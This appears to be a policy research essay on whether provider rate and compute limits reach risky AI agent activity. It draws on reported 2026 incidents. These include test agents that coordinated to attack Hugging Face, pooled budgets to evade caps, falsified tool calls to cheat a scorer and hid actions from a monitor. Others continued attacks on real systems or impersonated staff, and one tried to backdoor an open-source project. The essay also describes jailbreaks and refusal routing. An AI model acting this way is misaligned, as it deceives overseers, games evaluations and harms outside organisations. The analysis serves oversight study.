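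*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) uses a slightly wider definition of internal use. It also covers staff use of a released model when their version has extra capabilities, broader access or weaker safety filters.

Most of the limits on ordinary accounts have no equivalent inside an AI developer. Employees don't need to buy credit or wait to move up a tier. A manager can give a team a budget, but the company can raise it at any time.

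Internal agents may also be able to do serious harm with little compute. According to Delaney and colleagues, they often have access to training systems, safety tests, model weights, security controls and private code. An outside agent attacking a company must first get through its defenses, which took tens of millions of tokens in AISI's simulated networks. An internal agent with permission to edit training code could sabotage it with a small change, and the damage could carry over into later models. An agent or employee could also copy the weights out of the company, and the copy could then run on hardware the developer doesn't meter.

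Developers often use more advanced models internally than the ones they sell. Anthropic used an early version of Claude Mythos Preview internally from February 24, 2026, and announced the model 42 days later, on April 7. Even then, it gave access only to a small group of cybersecurity partners. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before releasing it. METR had three weeks to test GPT-5 before its release, but OpenAI may have been using it for longer.

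In hacking, open-weight models have recently trailed released closed models by four to seven months. A developer head start like the one with Mythos Preview would put open-weight models about 5.4 to 8.4 months behind the developer's first internal use.

Staff may also work with fewer safeguards. Developers make "helpful-only" versions of their models, which lack the public versions' safety filters, partly to test what a model can do when it doesn't refuse. Google said it would give Gemini 4 Argon to its own teams and trusted outside defenders without the cybersecurity restrictions that apply to other users, according to Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet's most advanced model yet*. Defenders need a model that will examine attacks, but an employee who misuses such a model, or an agent that goes wrong, faces fewer barriers than a customer would.

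Stix and colleagues expected companies to release fewer of their best models, because the first company to automate its research could extend its lead by keeping the models that do this work to itself. The evidence since then is mixed. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general sale, though it cited the risk of cyberattacks. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all released strong new models in the autumn of 2026, so competition for customers still gives companies a reason to release their best models.

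### How many agents do developers run?

In September 2026 Anthropic counted about 30,000 agents running at once on its most-used internal platform. OpenAI and Google don't appear to have published a comparable figure. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents for a single set of cybersecurity tests in July, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). At Google, thousands of employees were already using Argon for programming, research and writing when the company announced it on September 30 (ynet, *גוגל חושפת מודל AI חדש, אבל לא ממהרת לשחרר אותו לציבור*).

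These numbers can't be added together or used to rank the companies because they measure different things. Anthropic's is the number of agents running at one moment, OpenAI's is the number launched for one project, and Google's is a number of people, each of whom might run many agents or none.

The number of agents is also a poor measure of how much compute they use. If 30,000 agents all worked at the pace of GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy, AISI's harder simulated network, they would use almost 2.4 billion tokens a minute, about 240 times the input limit for Opus 5.5 on Anthropic's Scale tier. Many of Anthropic's agents were probably waiting for tools, tests or people, so the real figure could be much lower.

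A company that runs 30,000 agents does not get the work of 30,000 employees from them. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of its staff. But agents do much of the routine work at Anthropic. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its software in May 2026.

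### How much compute do they have?

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates each developer's computing capacity in H100-equivalents. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and Epoch AI converts other chips by comparing how many 8-bit operations they can perform per second. OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 (90% interval: 1.25 to 2.19 million), about four and a half times as many as a year earlier. Anthropic had over 1 million, up from about 209,000.

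Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI starts from the company's statement that it used 1.9 gigawatts of power. For Anthropic, Epoch AI relies mainly on an OpenAI memo to investors, which might be biased, and checks it against the size of the data centers that Amazon built for Anthropic. The estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab are even less certain, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026). Google rents out many of its chips or uses them for other parts of its business, so its total capacity is a poor guide to what DeepMind can use.

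These totals include the chips that serve customers. Epoch AI has separated research from customer use at three companies, using press reports for Anthropic and stock-market filings for the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai.

| Company and period | Research compute | Compute for serving customers | Research share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
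| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

Epoch AI calls its Anthropic figures somewhat speculative. It took the $4.1 billion from a report of Anthropic's spending on model training and calculated the $2.7 billion from a reported 40% profit margin on $4.5 billion of revenue.

Research compute includes training, which is separate from employees' use of agents for tasks such as fixing bugs. If the accounts count internal agents as research, the agents' share at Anthropic in 2025 was at most 60%, and may have been a small fraction of that.

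Training and running agents aren't clearly separate either. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the developer's software adjusts it according to the results. When the tasks involve tools and many steps, the model is working as an agent while it trains. Wijk and colleagues mention that OpenAI's agents had been leaving each other messages without permission during training since May 2026. A limit that covered only agents working for employees would not have applied to these agents.

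Spending on compute has grown quickly since 2025. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, compared with $6.8 billion on cloud computing in all of 2025. Toby Ord's argument that the cost of inference will hold users back applies least to companies with budgets this large.

A shortage of chips forces developers to choose between projects, since chips used for internal agents can't train a model or serve a customer at the same time. But it has almost no effect on a single agent, which costs too little to draw the attention of a manager looking for waste. At the price Epoch AI assumes for 2024, about $1.95 an hour for each H100-equivalent, renting OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 would cost $3.4 million an hour. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost about $11 an hour, roughly 1/300,000 of that.

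### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The most serious incident of 2026 happened on a developer's own systems. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk and Cotra from METR and Greenblatt from Redwood Research, both AI safety organizations, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which they had to turn a given software flaw into a working attack. About 95% of the agents involved in the Hugging Face attack ran on a research model that OpenAI didn't plan to sell. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, with its cybersecurity filters switched off for the test. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents, but they found ways to communicate and to reach outside systems.

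About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board, and about 700 took part in the attack. The attack seems to have been an attempt to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked so that the agents could cheat. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of its tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way. An agent with an impossible task can keep looking for a way around it until its budget runs out, and some of these agents had enough budget to run for many days.

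OpenAI gave the agents budgets of different sizes and asked the investigators not to publish them. The budgets restricted each agent, but the group could get around them by passing work along. About ten hours after the main message board began, the agent that started it handed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger remaining budget. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), the handover came as the first agent's budget ran down. The newcomer became one of the main organizers and gave out hundreds of assignments.

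Low budgets made some agents more useful to the group. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and persuaded them to try risky experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks. These agents had less to lose, and the others could learn from the results.

If agent *i* has a budget of *bᵢ* tokens, a group of *n* agents that share their work can use

T = Σ bᵢ, summed over i = 1 … n

Most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. If the 1,200 agents used an average of 10 million tokens each, they would have used 12 billion in total, the same as 120 attempts at The Last Ones with a full budget of 100 million each. Yet the average agent would have stayed well below a per-task limit of 25 million tokens, which would have stopped a lone agent in AISI's early tests of that attack.

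A cap on the whole experiment would probably not have caught them either. OpenAI had deliberately launched tens of thousands of agents. If there were at least 20,000, the 1,200 on the message board made up no more than about 6% of them. A cap high enough for the planned work would have left plenty of room for the attack. A rule triggered by many agents pursuing the same unplanned target would have been more useful, but applying it would have required monitoring what the agents were doing.

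The first warning came on July 4, when the agents sent so many requests to an internal software service that it stopped working; heavy token use did not raise the alarm. OpenAI's security staff began an investigation the next day and found that agents had gained administrator access to the service. A low limit on each agent's requests to that service might have prevented the outage or made the unusual activity easier to spot. Developers can set such limits on tools without reducing how much an agent may think or write.

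Around 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large fraction of the agents on the board stopped at the same time, including all the attack's known main coordinators. The investigators don't know why, but they think an outside process probably killed the agents, because they saw no sign that so many expected to run out of budget at the same time. The attack was already fading when Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on July 13.

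No customer limits applied to any of this, because OpenAI was running its own models for its own test. An ordinary customer running as many agents would have exceeded them. At the pace and cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's run on Zero Energy, 700 agents would use about 55 million tokens a minute, more than the 40 million that OpenAI allows for its Astra models on the Grow tier. They would also reach that tier's $200,000 monthly ceiling in about 26 hours. Published limits could therefore slow or stop a swarm of this size, though they hardly affect a single attacker. A customer with a large contract could arrange to avoid them.

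### Incidents during outside evaluations

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude had reached the open internet and gained unauthorized access to a real organization. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that the test environment was misconfigured and had been supplied by Irregular, a private evaluation company. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access. OpenAI later disclosed a similar case in tests Irregular had run on OpenAI's models.

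Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains how one of its tests went wrong. Its engineers had invented a name for the target company without noticing that it matched a little-known real domain. Internet access was on, and the model tried to get into the real domain in a handful of runs, though it stayed inside the simulation in the great majority.

The models in Anthropic's cases were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research prototype. Opus 4.7 recognized that it had reached real systems and continued. Mythos 5 noted that its actions would be a real attack, then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. Only the prototype stopped on its own, but Anthropic thinks it still went too far.

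These accounts don't give the agents' token budgets or time limits, but a tighter budget looks like the wrong remedy. There were three cases in 141,006 runs, or about one in 47,000, and a limit low enough to prevent them would have cut short many proper tests. Anthropic's limits for customers wouldn't have helped either, because the runs were part of its own testing. Closing the internet connection would have prevented the harm at any budget.

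The records of those runs were more valuable than a cap would have been, because Anthropic could search them afterwards. But an earlier review missed another incident, in which an early version of Claude broke into outside systems during tests in January. Counting the agent's tokens did not reveal the attack either. Anthropic found the incident only in August and disclosed it in September, according to a Reuters report carried by ynet.

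AISI had its own incident while testing Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on two simulated networks. According to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026), AISI found 19 unauthorized actions on the live internet across 10 of 122 runs. One Mythos 5 agent spent 34 hours trying to get malicious code into a real open-source project, but the maintainer rejected the code. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, and the developers' cyber filters were off, so ordinary customers couldn't have used the models in this form. AISI says there is no clear indication of similar activity outside tests.

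A sandbox that closed after 24 hours, as some commercial ones do, would have interrupted that agent ten hours before it gave up or finished. But ending one run didn't necessarily end the attempt, because, as at OpenAI, an agent could continue work that another had started. One agent had left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them.

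The third-party evaluation that Epoch AI reported in November wasn't internal use, although some headlines attributed it to Google. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026) describes three events in October involving Trajectory Labs, PBC, an AI safety company. Trajectory Labs says its agents ran on Gemini 4 Argon, which Epoch AI hasn't independently confirmed. GeekWeek's *Niewinny asystent?* reports that the agents ran with the API's built-in safeguards on. Trajectory Labs was therefore apparently using Google's model as a customer would.

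The researchers told the agents never to stop or give up, and asked them to find the official answers to mathematics problems that didn't exist. On October 20, about 40 agents started searching Epoch AI's website for administrator passwords and test records. Epoch AI's staff noticed and opened a channel for the agents to write to them. Tom's Hardware France's *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini* reports that the agents made 36,411 web requests and sent 487 messages in three hours, and that some of the messages came from agents pretending to be Epoch AI employees. The agents didn't get any private data.

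This is the only one of the four incidents in which a provider's published limits could clearly have applied. Each agent made about five web requests a minute, a modest pace. If each agent cost as much per minute as GPT-6.2 Astra did on Zero Energy, the 40 agents together would have cost about $73 every ten minutes. That would have exceeded Google's spring 2026 ten-minute spending limits on its two lower paid tiers, but not the $200 limit on its highest. Trajectory Labs' actual tier and costs aren't public, and Argon's price may be quite different, so this shows only that such a limit could matter.

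### Is internal compute unmetered?

AI developers count or restrict at least some of their own use, although people sometimes describe it as unmetered. In the July incident, OpenAI had given its agents budgets, and the agents had rough information about how much was left. Anthropic also tracks what its agents cost. According to gentic.news's summary of *When AI builds itself*, one safety research project used 800 hours of compute and cost about $18,000, or $22.50 an hour.

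This rationing also applied to Wijk and colleagues, who used AI agents to read the transcripts. OpenAI first limited these agents to 40 million tokens a minute, then raised the limit to 180 million on the team's second visit and 400 million on their third. The team used about $400,000 of free credit in six days. But when they asked for the exact time of each action in the transcripts, OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct these with the time and compute available. So OpenAI raised a limit within days for work it considered important, but turned down other work partly for lack of compute.

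Some laws now require AI developers to report on the risks of internal use, but no outsider limits how much compute their agents may use. Developers set those limits themselves, mostly on the basis of cost and priorities. A research team that wants a bigger budget has to show that its project is worthwhile, which is a separate question from whether its agents might attack someone.

Stix and colleagues proposed internal rules that would be closer to a safety limit. A company would decide who may use an advanced model and under what conditions, with several levels of access according to need. One internal team would monitor use, and a separate board would oversee decisions to deploy a model. The report's five main recommendations don't include a compute cap, but a company could set one for each level of access. An employee who needs help with ordinary code could have a small compute allowance,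 while a group testing cyberattacks could have a large one under closer supervision.

Such rules would help most against an employee who misuses a model, because the company would know who was asking and could compare the request with that person's job. They would help less against agents that already have permission to use large amounts of compute, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

A complete meter could also reveal agents that nobody had authorized. In February and March 2026, METR examined whether internal agents could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. According to Trajectory Labs' *Could Frontier Labs' Internal Agents Already Go Rogue?*, an announcement for a talk on the study, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. A company could look for such agents by comparing the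 compute its chips deliver with the compute its approved jobs account for:

U = C − Σ cⱼ

where *C* is the total delivered, *cⱼ* is the amount that approved job *j* recorded and *U* is the amount left unexplained. A large *U* would be a reason to investigate.

This check misses agents that hide inside an approved job, because they add nothing to *U*. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were all in approved runs. With more than a million chips, even small errors in the records could also conceal a few hundred agents. If *C* were 1.74 million H100-equivalents, a 0.1% error would be 1,740 H100-equivalents.

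The records would also have to be kept where the agents can't change them. In the July incident, at least 96 transcripts contained falsified tool calls, in which the agent appeared to run one command while the system ran another. The agents did this as a small-scale test of ways to fool the scorer, and the investigators found no case of anyone successfully rewriting earlier records. An agent trying to get more compute would have a similar reason to falsify its usage records.

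Even accurate metering is of limited use if the company can't act on it quickly. ynet, citing Reuters and Bloomberg, reported that an agent at OpenAI got onto the network from a test environment that was supposed to be isolated. The monitoring system detected this within minutes, but the automatic stop failed and the agent continued for more than two hours. At GPT-6.2 Astra's pace on Zero Energy, an agent could use about 9.5 million tokens in two hours. A limit of 30,000 tokens a minute would cap that at 3.6 million. A low rate limit is therefore somewhat useful as a backup when other controls fail, though some difficult attacks need fewer than 3.6 million tokens.

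### The pauses of 2026

The strictest limits on internal agents in 2026 were temporary pauses. OpenAI paused some evaluations after the outage in early July, while it investigated the agents' administrator access. It approved a restart on July 7. The following evening, agents in the new runs set up the message board they later used to organize the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had fixed the vulnerability it knew about and erased the earlier messages, but it had restarted tens of thousands of agents with the same incentive to cheat.

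OpenAI had also temporarily withdrawn access to another internal model that had bypassed company controls, according to the newsletter attacksurfaceai. In one case, the model deliberately disguised its actions to avoid a monitor. OpenAI reported this the day before its part in the Hugging Face incident became public.

Longer pauses followed in August. OpenAI announced on August 18 that it had paused, for two weeks, the reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28. Kahn (2026) noted on September 1, in *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face*, that Anthropic had also suspended part of its training. That pause covered the riskier reinforcement learning environments and lasted several weeks. Anthropic also halted outside cyber evaluations.

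On September 20, an OpenAI agent in a training run got past its network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run, then said it would pause all other training, evaluation and inference in which its most capable models used tools. It promised to resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

These pauses show that developers can restrict their own agents far more severely than they restrict a customer who reaches a rate limit. The pauses applied to kinds of work, such as tool use or certain training environments, regardless of how many tokens an agent had used. That fits the incidents better than a token limit would, because the agents did harm through what they could access. But a pause also stops useful work, so the company has a strong incentive to end it soon, and the company itself judges when that is safe.

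Outsiders can't tell from total compute spending whether a developer is keeping to a training pause. A company that rents its chips on long contracts pays for them whether or not it uses them, and it can give idle ones to other projects. Anthropic's compute bill was nearly $10 billion for the third quarter, which included the months in which it suspended some training.

The main developers have continued to release models since October. Google released Argon on October 13, GeekWeek reports. Trajectory Labs suspended all its tests of this kind on November 2, after its agents had kept trying to get around restrictions even in isolated environments. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, less than two months after it announced its broadest pause, and by December 1 AISI had published results from running the model as an agent with hacking tools.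 So OpenAI must have allowed its most capable models to use tools again in at least some settings. This doesn't show whether it has resumed all the training it stopped in September, or what new limits its internal agents now have.

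## How much risky agent activity can provider limits reach?

Nobody can measure the share of risky agent activity that provider limits reach, because no one counts self-hosted activity and developers publish little about their internal use. The share depends mainly on how much riskier the channels without limits are than ordinary accounts, and on how low providers are willing to set their limits. In the invented example below, limits reach 47% of activity if all of it is equally risky and 29% if those channels are riskier. The 29% drops to 22% if a quarter of the blocked activity continues elsewhere.

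### A formula for reach

For each channel *i*, let *a* be its share of all agent activity, *w* the risk per unit of that activity and *b* the probability that a provider-side limit binds. Reach is

R = Σ aᵢ·wᵢ·bᵢ / Σ aᵢ·wᵢ, summed over the five channels

The denominator is the total risk, and the numerator is the part of that risk on which a limit binds. Every input in this table is made up to show how the formula works.

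| Channel | Share *a* | Probability *b* | Risk weight *w* | a·w | a·w·b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accounts | 50% | 0.8 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Large contracts | 20% | 0.2 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Hosted open weights | 10% | 0.3 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Self-hosting | 10% | 0 | 3 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Internal use | 10% | 0 | 5 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Total | 100% | | | 1.60 | 0.47 |

With these weights, reach is 0.47 / 1.60, or 29%. If every channel had a weight of 1, the denominator would be 1 and reach would be 47%. The numerator is 0.47 in both cases, because the extra weight falls only on channels where no limit binds.

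The value of *b* is zero for self-hosting because no provider meters it. It is also zero for internal use because the limits a developer sets for customers don't apply to its own agents. The developer does meter those agents, and counting its internal budgets as limits would raise *b* for internal use above zero.

Ordinary accounts contribute 0.40 of the 0.47, so the result depends mostly on their *b* of 0.8. That value is generous, because even a $500 monthly ceiling allows two runs like GPT-6.2 Astra's against AISI's hardened network. If *b* for ordinary accounts were 0.1, reach would fall to 12% at equal risk and 7.5% with the unequal weights. To approach the example's figures, providers would have to set much lower limits for customers they don't know.

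Reach also differs from the share of harm that limits prevent, because an attack that takes two days instead of one counts as reached even if it succeeds. The formula assumes that, within a channel, limits bind as often on dangerous work as on harmless work. If the dangerous users are better at splitting their work among accounts, the true figure is lower.

### What should count as activity?

The shares in the example could be of tokens, compute or agents, and the choice of unit changes the answer. In August 2026, open-weight models handled 56% of the tokens on Vercel's AI Gateway but received only 14% of customers' spending. If limits had a 0.8 probability of binding on closed models and a 0.3 probability on open ones, reach would be 52% measured by tokens and 73% measured by spending.

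The next table changes one assumption at a time in the equal-risk example. When one channel's share rises, the other shares shrink in proportion. These changes are also invented, but each reflects a real difference between the yardsticks.

| Yardstick | Change to the example | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| Activity, as above | None | 47% |
| Tokens | Hosted open weights rise to 30% | 43% |
| Agents running at once | Self-hosting rises to 30% | 37% |
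| Compute | Internal use rises to 40% | 31% |
| Recorded incidents | All of them occur on ordinary accounts | 80% |
| Worst possible harm | Risk weights of 3 for self-hosting and 50 for internal use | 8% |

Tokens are the easiest to count where there is a meter, but they give harmless and dangerous work the same weight.

Measuring by compute gives more weight to large models, which are usually more capable, and to developers with big research budgets. But Ansari points out that as algorithms become more efficient, a dangerous capability needs less compute, so a threshold that identifies it today will miss it later. An attack that became easier because it needed less compute would also seem less important under this measure.

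Counting agents raises the share of anyone who runs many small models. It also weights individual events oddly. The July attack on Hugging Face involved about 700 agents, so it would count about 700 times as much as an equally harmful attack by one agent.

Recorded incidents are closer to harm than any of these, but which incidents get recorded depends on who is looking for them. The worst possible harm is the most relevant measure for someone worried about catastrophes, but it is also the hardest to estimate. As the weight on one channel grows, reach approaches that channel's value of *b*. If the worst event would start inside a developer or on a state's own servers, reach is close to zero, however well the limits work on ordinary accounts.

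For common crimes such as data theft, expected harm seems the right measure, and recorded incidents, adjusted for undetected ones, are the best available guide to it. Token and compute shares are a poor substitute because they mainly show where customers do ordinary work.

### Would limits have stopped the recorded attacks?

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group that it believes was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

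People chose the campaign's targets and approved the main steps. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work, such as scanning networks, writing attack code, testing stolen passwords and sorting stolen data. In one example, the agent worked for one to four hours and its human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. The campaign therefore depended on a steady supply of inference compute, and slowing the agents would have slowed nearly all of it.

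A rate limit would have slowed the attackers only if it was low enough. At its peak, the campaign made several requests a second. Anthropic's documentation from May 2026, which Ansari archived, gave its lowest tier 50 requests and 30,000 input tokens a minute. If the campaign was making five requests a second, or 300 a minute, the request limit would have cut one account's pace to a sixth, though the attackers had more than one account. By December, the lowest standard tier allowed 4,000 requests a minute for Opus 5.5, far more than the campaign would have needed.

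The campaign ended because Anthropic noticed it. The operators had told Claude that they worked for security companies and were testing defenses, and had split the attack into tasks that each looked legitimate. This worked until the sustained activity triggered detection. Anthropic then spent ten days tracing the operation and banning accounts as it found them. A tighter limit could have reduced the damage during those days, but it would also have reduced the volume of activity that led to the group's detection.

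Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes later cases that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Some involved long, continuous work that a monthly cap could restrict. One group in China, which included two undergraduates, had agents search for software flaws around the clock. A single workflow aimed at network equipment produced more than a dozen possible, previously unknown flaws in a month.

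Other attackers avoided the limits on their own accounts by using someone else's. A French-speaking hacktivist built a scanner that found exposed API keys, then rotated among them so the traffic blended in with the owners' normal use. The hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys and got into at least 14 of 42 targets, which included political parties and media organizations. Members of a criminal network known as ShinyHunters stole a key during one break-in and used it for about three weeks to attack others. A third attacker's software switched to a victim's keys automatically.

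A strict limit on new accounts does nothing to stop attacks that use stolen keys. The formula for reach counts activity on a stolen key under the victim's channel. An attack that would have had a *b* of 0.8 on a new account has a *b* of 0.2 if the stolen key belongs to a company with a large contract.

### Biological research on Claude

The same document describes five cases of biological research that could support weapons development. Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists intended harm, and it withholds their names and countries. In all five cases, the scientists got around the company's regional restrictions. These cases suggest that compute limits would do very little in this field.

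In one case, a reseller's customer spent about an hour using Claude Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application on how orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, disable the immune system. In another, a researcher planning experiments on bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. No published limit would have affected this use, which was at most a few hundred messages a day.

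Automated classifiers that block high-risk biology on Anthropic's stronger models did restrict the bird flu researcher. The researcher had to use Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic judges provided mainly clerical help. The classifiers limited the quality of the help but not the number of tokens the researcher could use.

The classifiers also had gaps. Anthropic had designed them to stop novices from making known weapons, so they did little to impede two cases involving venoms and toxins, in which researchers were designing new molecules that could become either medicines or poisons. Anthropic concludes that the only safe way to offer its most advanced biological abilities is through programs for trusted users. A token cap would not help to distinguish work on medicines from work on poisons.

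### Why the records favor closed services

Anthropic acknowledged in its espionage report that it could see only the use of Claude, so every case it found involved its own models. Any provider that searched its own logs would have the same limitation. Providers' reports, taken together, will therefore always make misuse appear to happen mostly on services that providers can monitor.

Suppose that 100 cases of misuse occur, 60 on providers' accounts and 40 on self-hosted models. Providers detect half of the cases on their accounts, and outsiders detect one in 50 of the self-hosted cases. The records would contain 30 account cases and, on average, 0.8 self-hosted cases. Accounts would make up about 97% of recorded misuse, although their true share is 60%. If limits had a 0.8 probability of binding in each account case and never bound in self-hosted cases, someone using the records would estimate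 that limits reach 78% of misuse, when the correct figure is 48%.

Dividing the number of recorded cases by the detection rate would correct the bias, but nobody knows that rate for self-hosted models. One recorded case could represent 50 real ones if outsiders detect 2% of them, or 500 if they detect 0.2%.

CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Mindgard, a company that helps organizations defend their AI systems, spent a week getting Moonshot's open-weight Kimi 2.6 to ignore its safeguards. The model then produced instructions for bombs and chemical weapons. Someone could do the same on their own hardware without Moonshot knowing. CBS News also found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face by searching for "abliterated", a term for models altered to stop refusing requests. That number shows how easy such models are to get,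 but not how many people use them to cause harm.

Victims can report attacks by self-hosted agents, but their logs show network traffic and stolen files, not which model chose the commands. Some of these attacks have probably been recorded as ordinary hacking.

Detection also varies within a provider's own service. In one of the biology cases, a platform serving dozens of life scientists sent their requests through a service with zero data retention, which kept the content hidden. After the bans, its users continued to reach Claude through partners with the same arrangement. Large contracts may therefore look safer in the records partly because providers can read less of the activity under them.

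Anthropic says it chose its most notable and novel cases, so they are a poor guide to how common each type of misuse is. In a broader search, it examined 30 days of activity linked to state institutions it considers adversarial and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic sells closed models, so it has a commercial reason to emphasize what a closed service can detect. But it also reports its own failures, such as an operator who regained access within days of a ban.

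In some of the cases, the actor used Claude alongside tools that ran outside it. One actor in China used Claude to build software for choosing air-defense targets, and ran a self-hosted model on an internal network that connected to the same software. A group in Yemen that used Claude to write missile guidance code had also built a simulation toolkit that worked offline without Claude. Anthropic could observe only the part of each project that passed through Claude.

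### How well do limits hold up against different adversaries?

Ansari evaluates rate limiting against twelve types of adversary, which combine three levels of capability with four roles. The roles include deployers, who run a model and provide access to it, and fine-tuners, who train a model further. The highest capability level includes states.

| Adversary's capability | Developer | Deployer | User | Fine-tuner |
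|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Not applicable | Adequate | Adequate | Not applicable |
| Medium | Not applicable | Partial | Partial | Not applicable |
| High | Not applicable | Partial | Partial | Not applicable |

The ratings for users fit the cases above. A low limit would hold back a casual user with one account, but a capable group can use several accounts or stolen keys. Other mechanisms also weaken against more capable users. Ansari rates thirteen of the twenty mechanisms in the survey as adequate against a low-capability user, six against a medium-capability user and three against a high-capability user.

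Rate limiting looks stronger than it is because none of its ratings are "inadequate". Half are "not applicable", because the survey covers the point of use and a developer or fine-tuner mostly acts before then. Those ratings are reasonable for comparing mechanisms, but a developer's internal agents can still cause harm, so a calculation of reach has to include them, with a *b* of zero.

Ansari rates seventeen of the twenty mechanisms as inadequate against a highly capable state that deploys a model itself, and the other three as partial. Those three are rate limiting, cryptographic signing of an agent's tool calls, and attestation, in which secure hardware proves what code it is running. Most of the others fail because the state can run the model on its own equipment, outside the systems that contain the meters and filters.

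The partial rating for rate limiting is hard to accept for a self-hosting state. The survey's reason is that even such a state must go through a commercial platform to operate at commercial scale. But a state that owns enough chips needs the platform only for closed models it can't run itself. That is a real constraint while open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking by four to seven months. For a state that is content with open weights, or has trained or stolen a model, "inadequate" seems more accurate.

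These ratings are also one person's judgment. A second rater checked a sample of the survey's ratings of how ready each mechanism is, but did not check the ratings against adversaries.

Provider limits are also harder to apply to decentralized networks such as Petals. According to Ansari, these networks can split a single request among machines in different places with different owners. No one company would then see the whole run or be able to cap it.

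### Where does blocked activity go?

A user who reaches a limit can wait, pay more, give up or move to another channel. There is clear evidence that some users move, but most of it is about how users respond to refusals and prices. There is little direct evidence about compute limits, probably because so few of them restrict users in practice.

Hugging Face tried to study an attack with closed models after OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July. CBS News reports that the safeguards on Claude Opus and Fable misclassified its reverse engineering as an attempted attack and blocked it, so Hugging Face switched to open-weight models. It had a good reason to switch, because the restriction had stopped a victim from investigating a crime and good open-weight models were available.

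The platform for life scientists moved its requests more systematically. Anthropic's classifier had blocked a grant application for research that would make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The platform's developer then built a fallback that sent such requests to a competitor's model, and the research continued. Before each release, an automated test sent prompts that Claude would normally reject and failed if any reached Claude. Anthropic found that Claude had written much of this code, because the developer had described it as a way to deal with excessive refusals.

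Prices had a weaker effect in a case described by MLOps Community's *The Affordable AI Agents*, a consultant's account of a customer with 5,000 software developers. On June 1, 2026, GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, began charging by usage, and the customer's bill rose fivefold in a month. The customer compared the cost of self-hosting with that of a commercial API for about 1.85 million requests a month:

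| Option | Estimated monthly cost |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, through Google's API | $61,050 |
| GLM-5.2, self-hosted on rented machines | $88,804, plus staff |
| Claude Opus 4.8, through an API | $185,000 |
| Claude Fable 5, through an API | $370,000 |

Running the machines would also take one or two engineers, at $20,000 to $40,000 a month. Self-hosting GLM-5.2 would therefore cost more than the cheap closed model but much less than the expensive ones. The customer hadn't left Copilot when the consultant wrote. The consultant planned to self-host small open-weight models for predictable tasks that run all day, so the provider would no longer meter that work, and to keep using commercial APIs for the rest.

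So even a fivefold increase didn't make this customer leave at once. One company's experience doesn't show how customers in general behave, and the rapid growth in open-weight models' share of marketplace traffic suggests that others have been quicker to leave. But some of that growth may come from new work rather than work that customers moved.

The delays that deter a business from running its own models may matter less to an attacker. MLOps Community rejected running models on programmers' laptops partly because a Mac took 45 to 60 seconds to process 10,000 tokens, compared with one or two seconds for Google's service. That is too slow for a programmer waiting for an answer, but it may not matter to someone who leaves an agent running overnight.

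An attacker who moves from a closed model to an open-weight one loses capability. The open-weight model may fail at a long attack that the closed one could finish, and the attacker may need new software and skills to run it. In the bird flu case, for example, the researcher kept working, but with much less useful models.

### How much does displacement reduce reach?

Let *d* be the fraction of blocked activity that continues in another channel, and *k* its risk there compared with its original risk. The net reach is then

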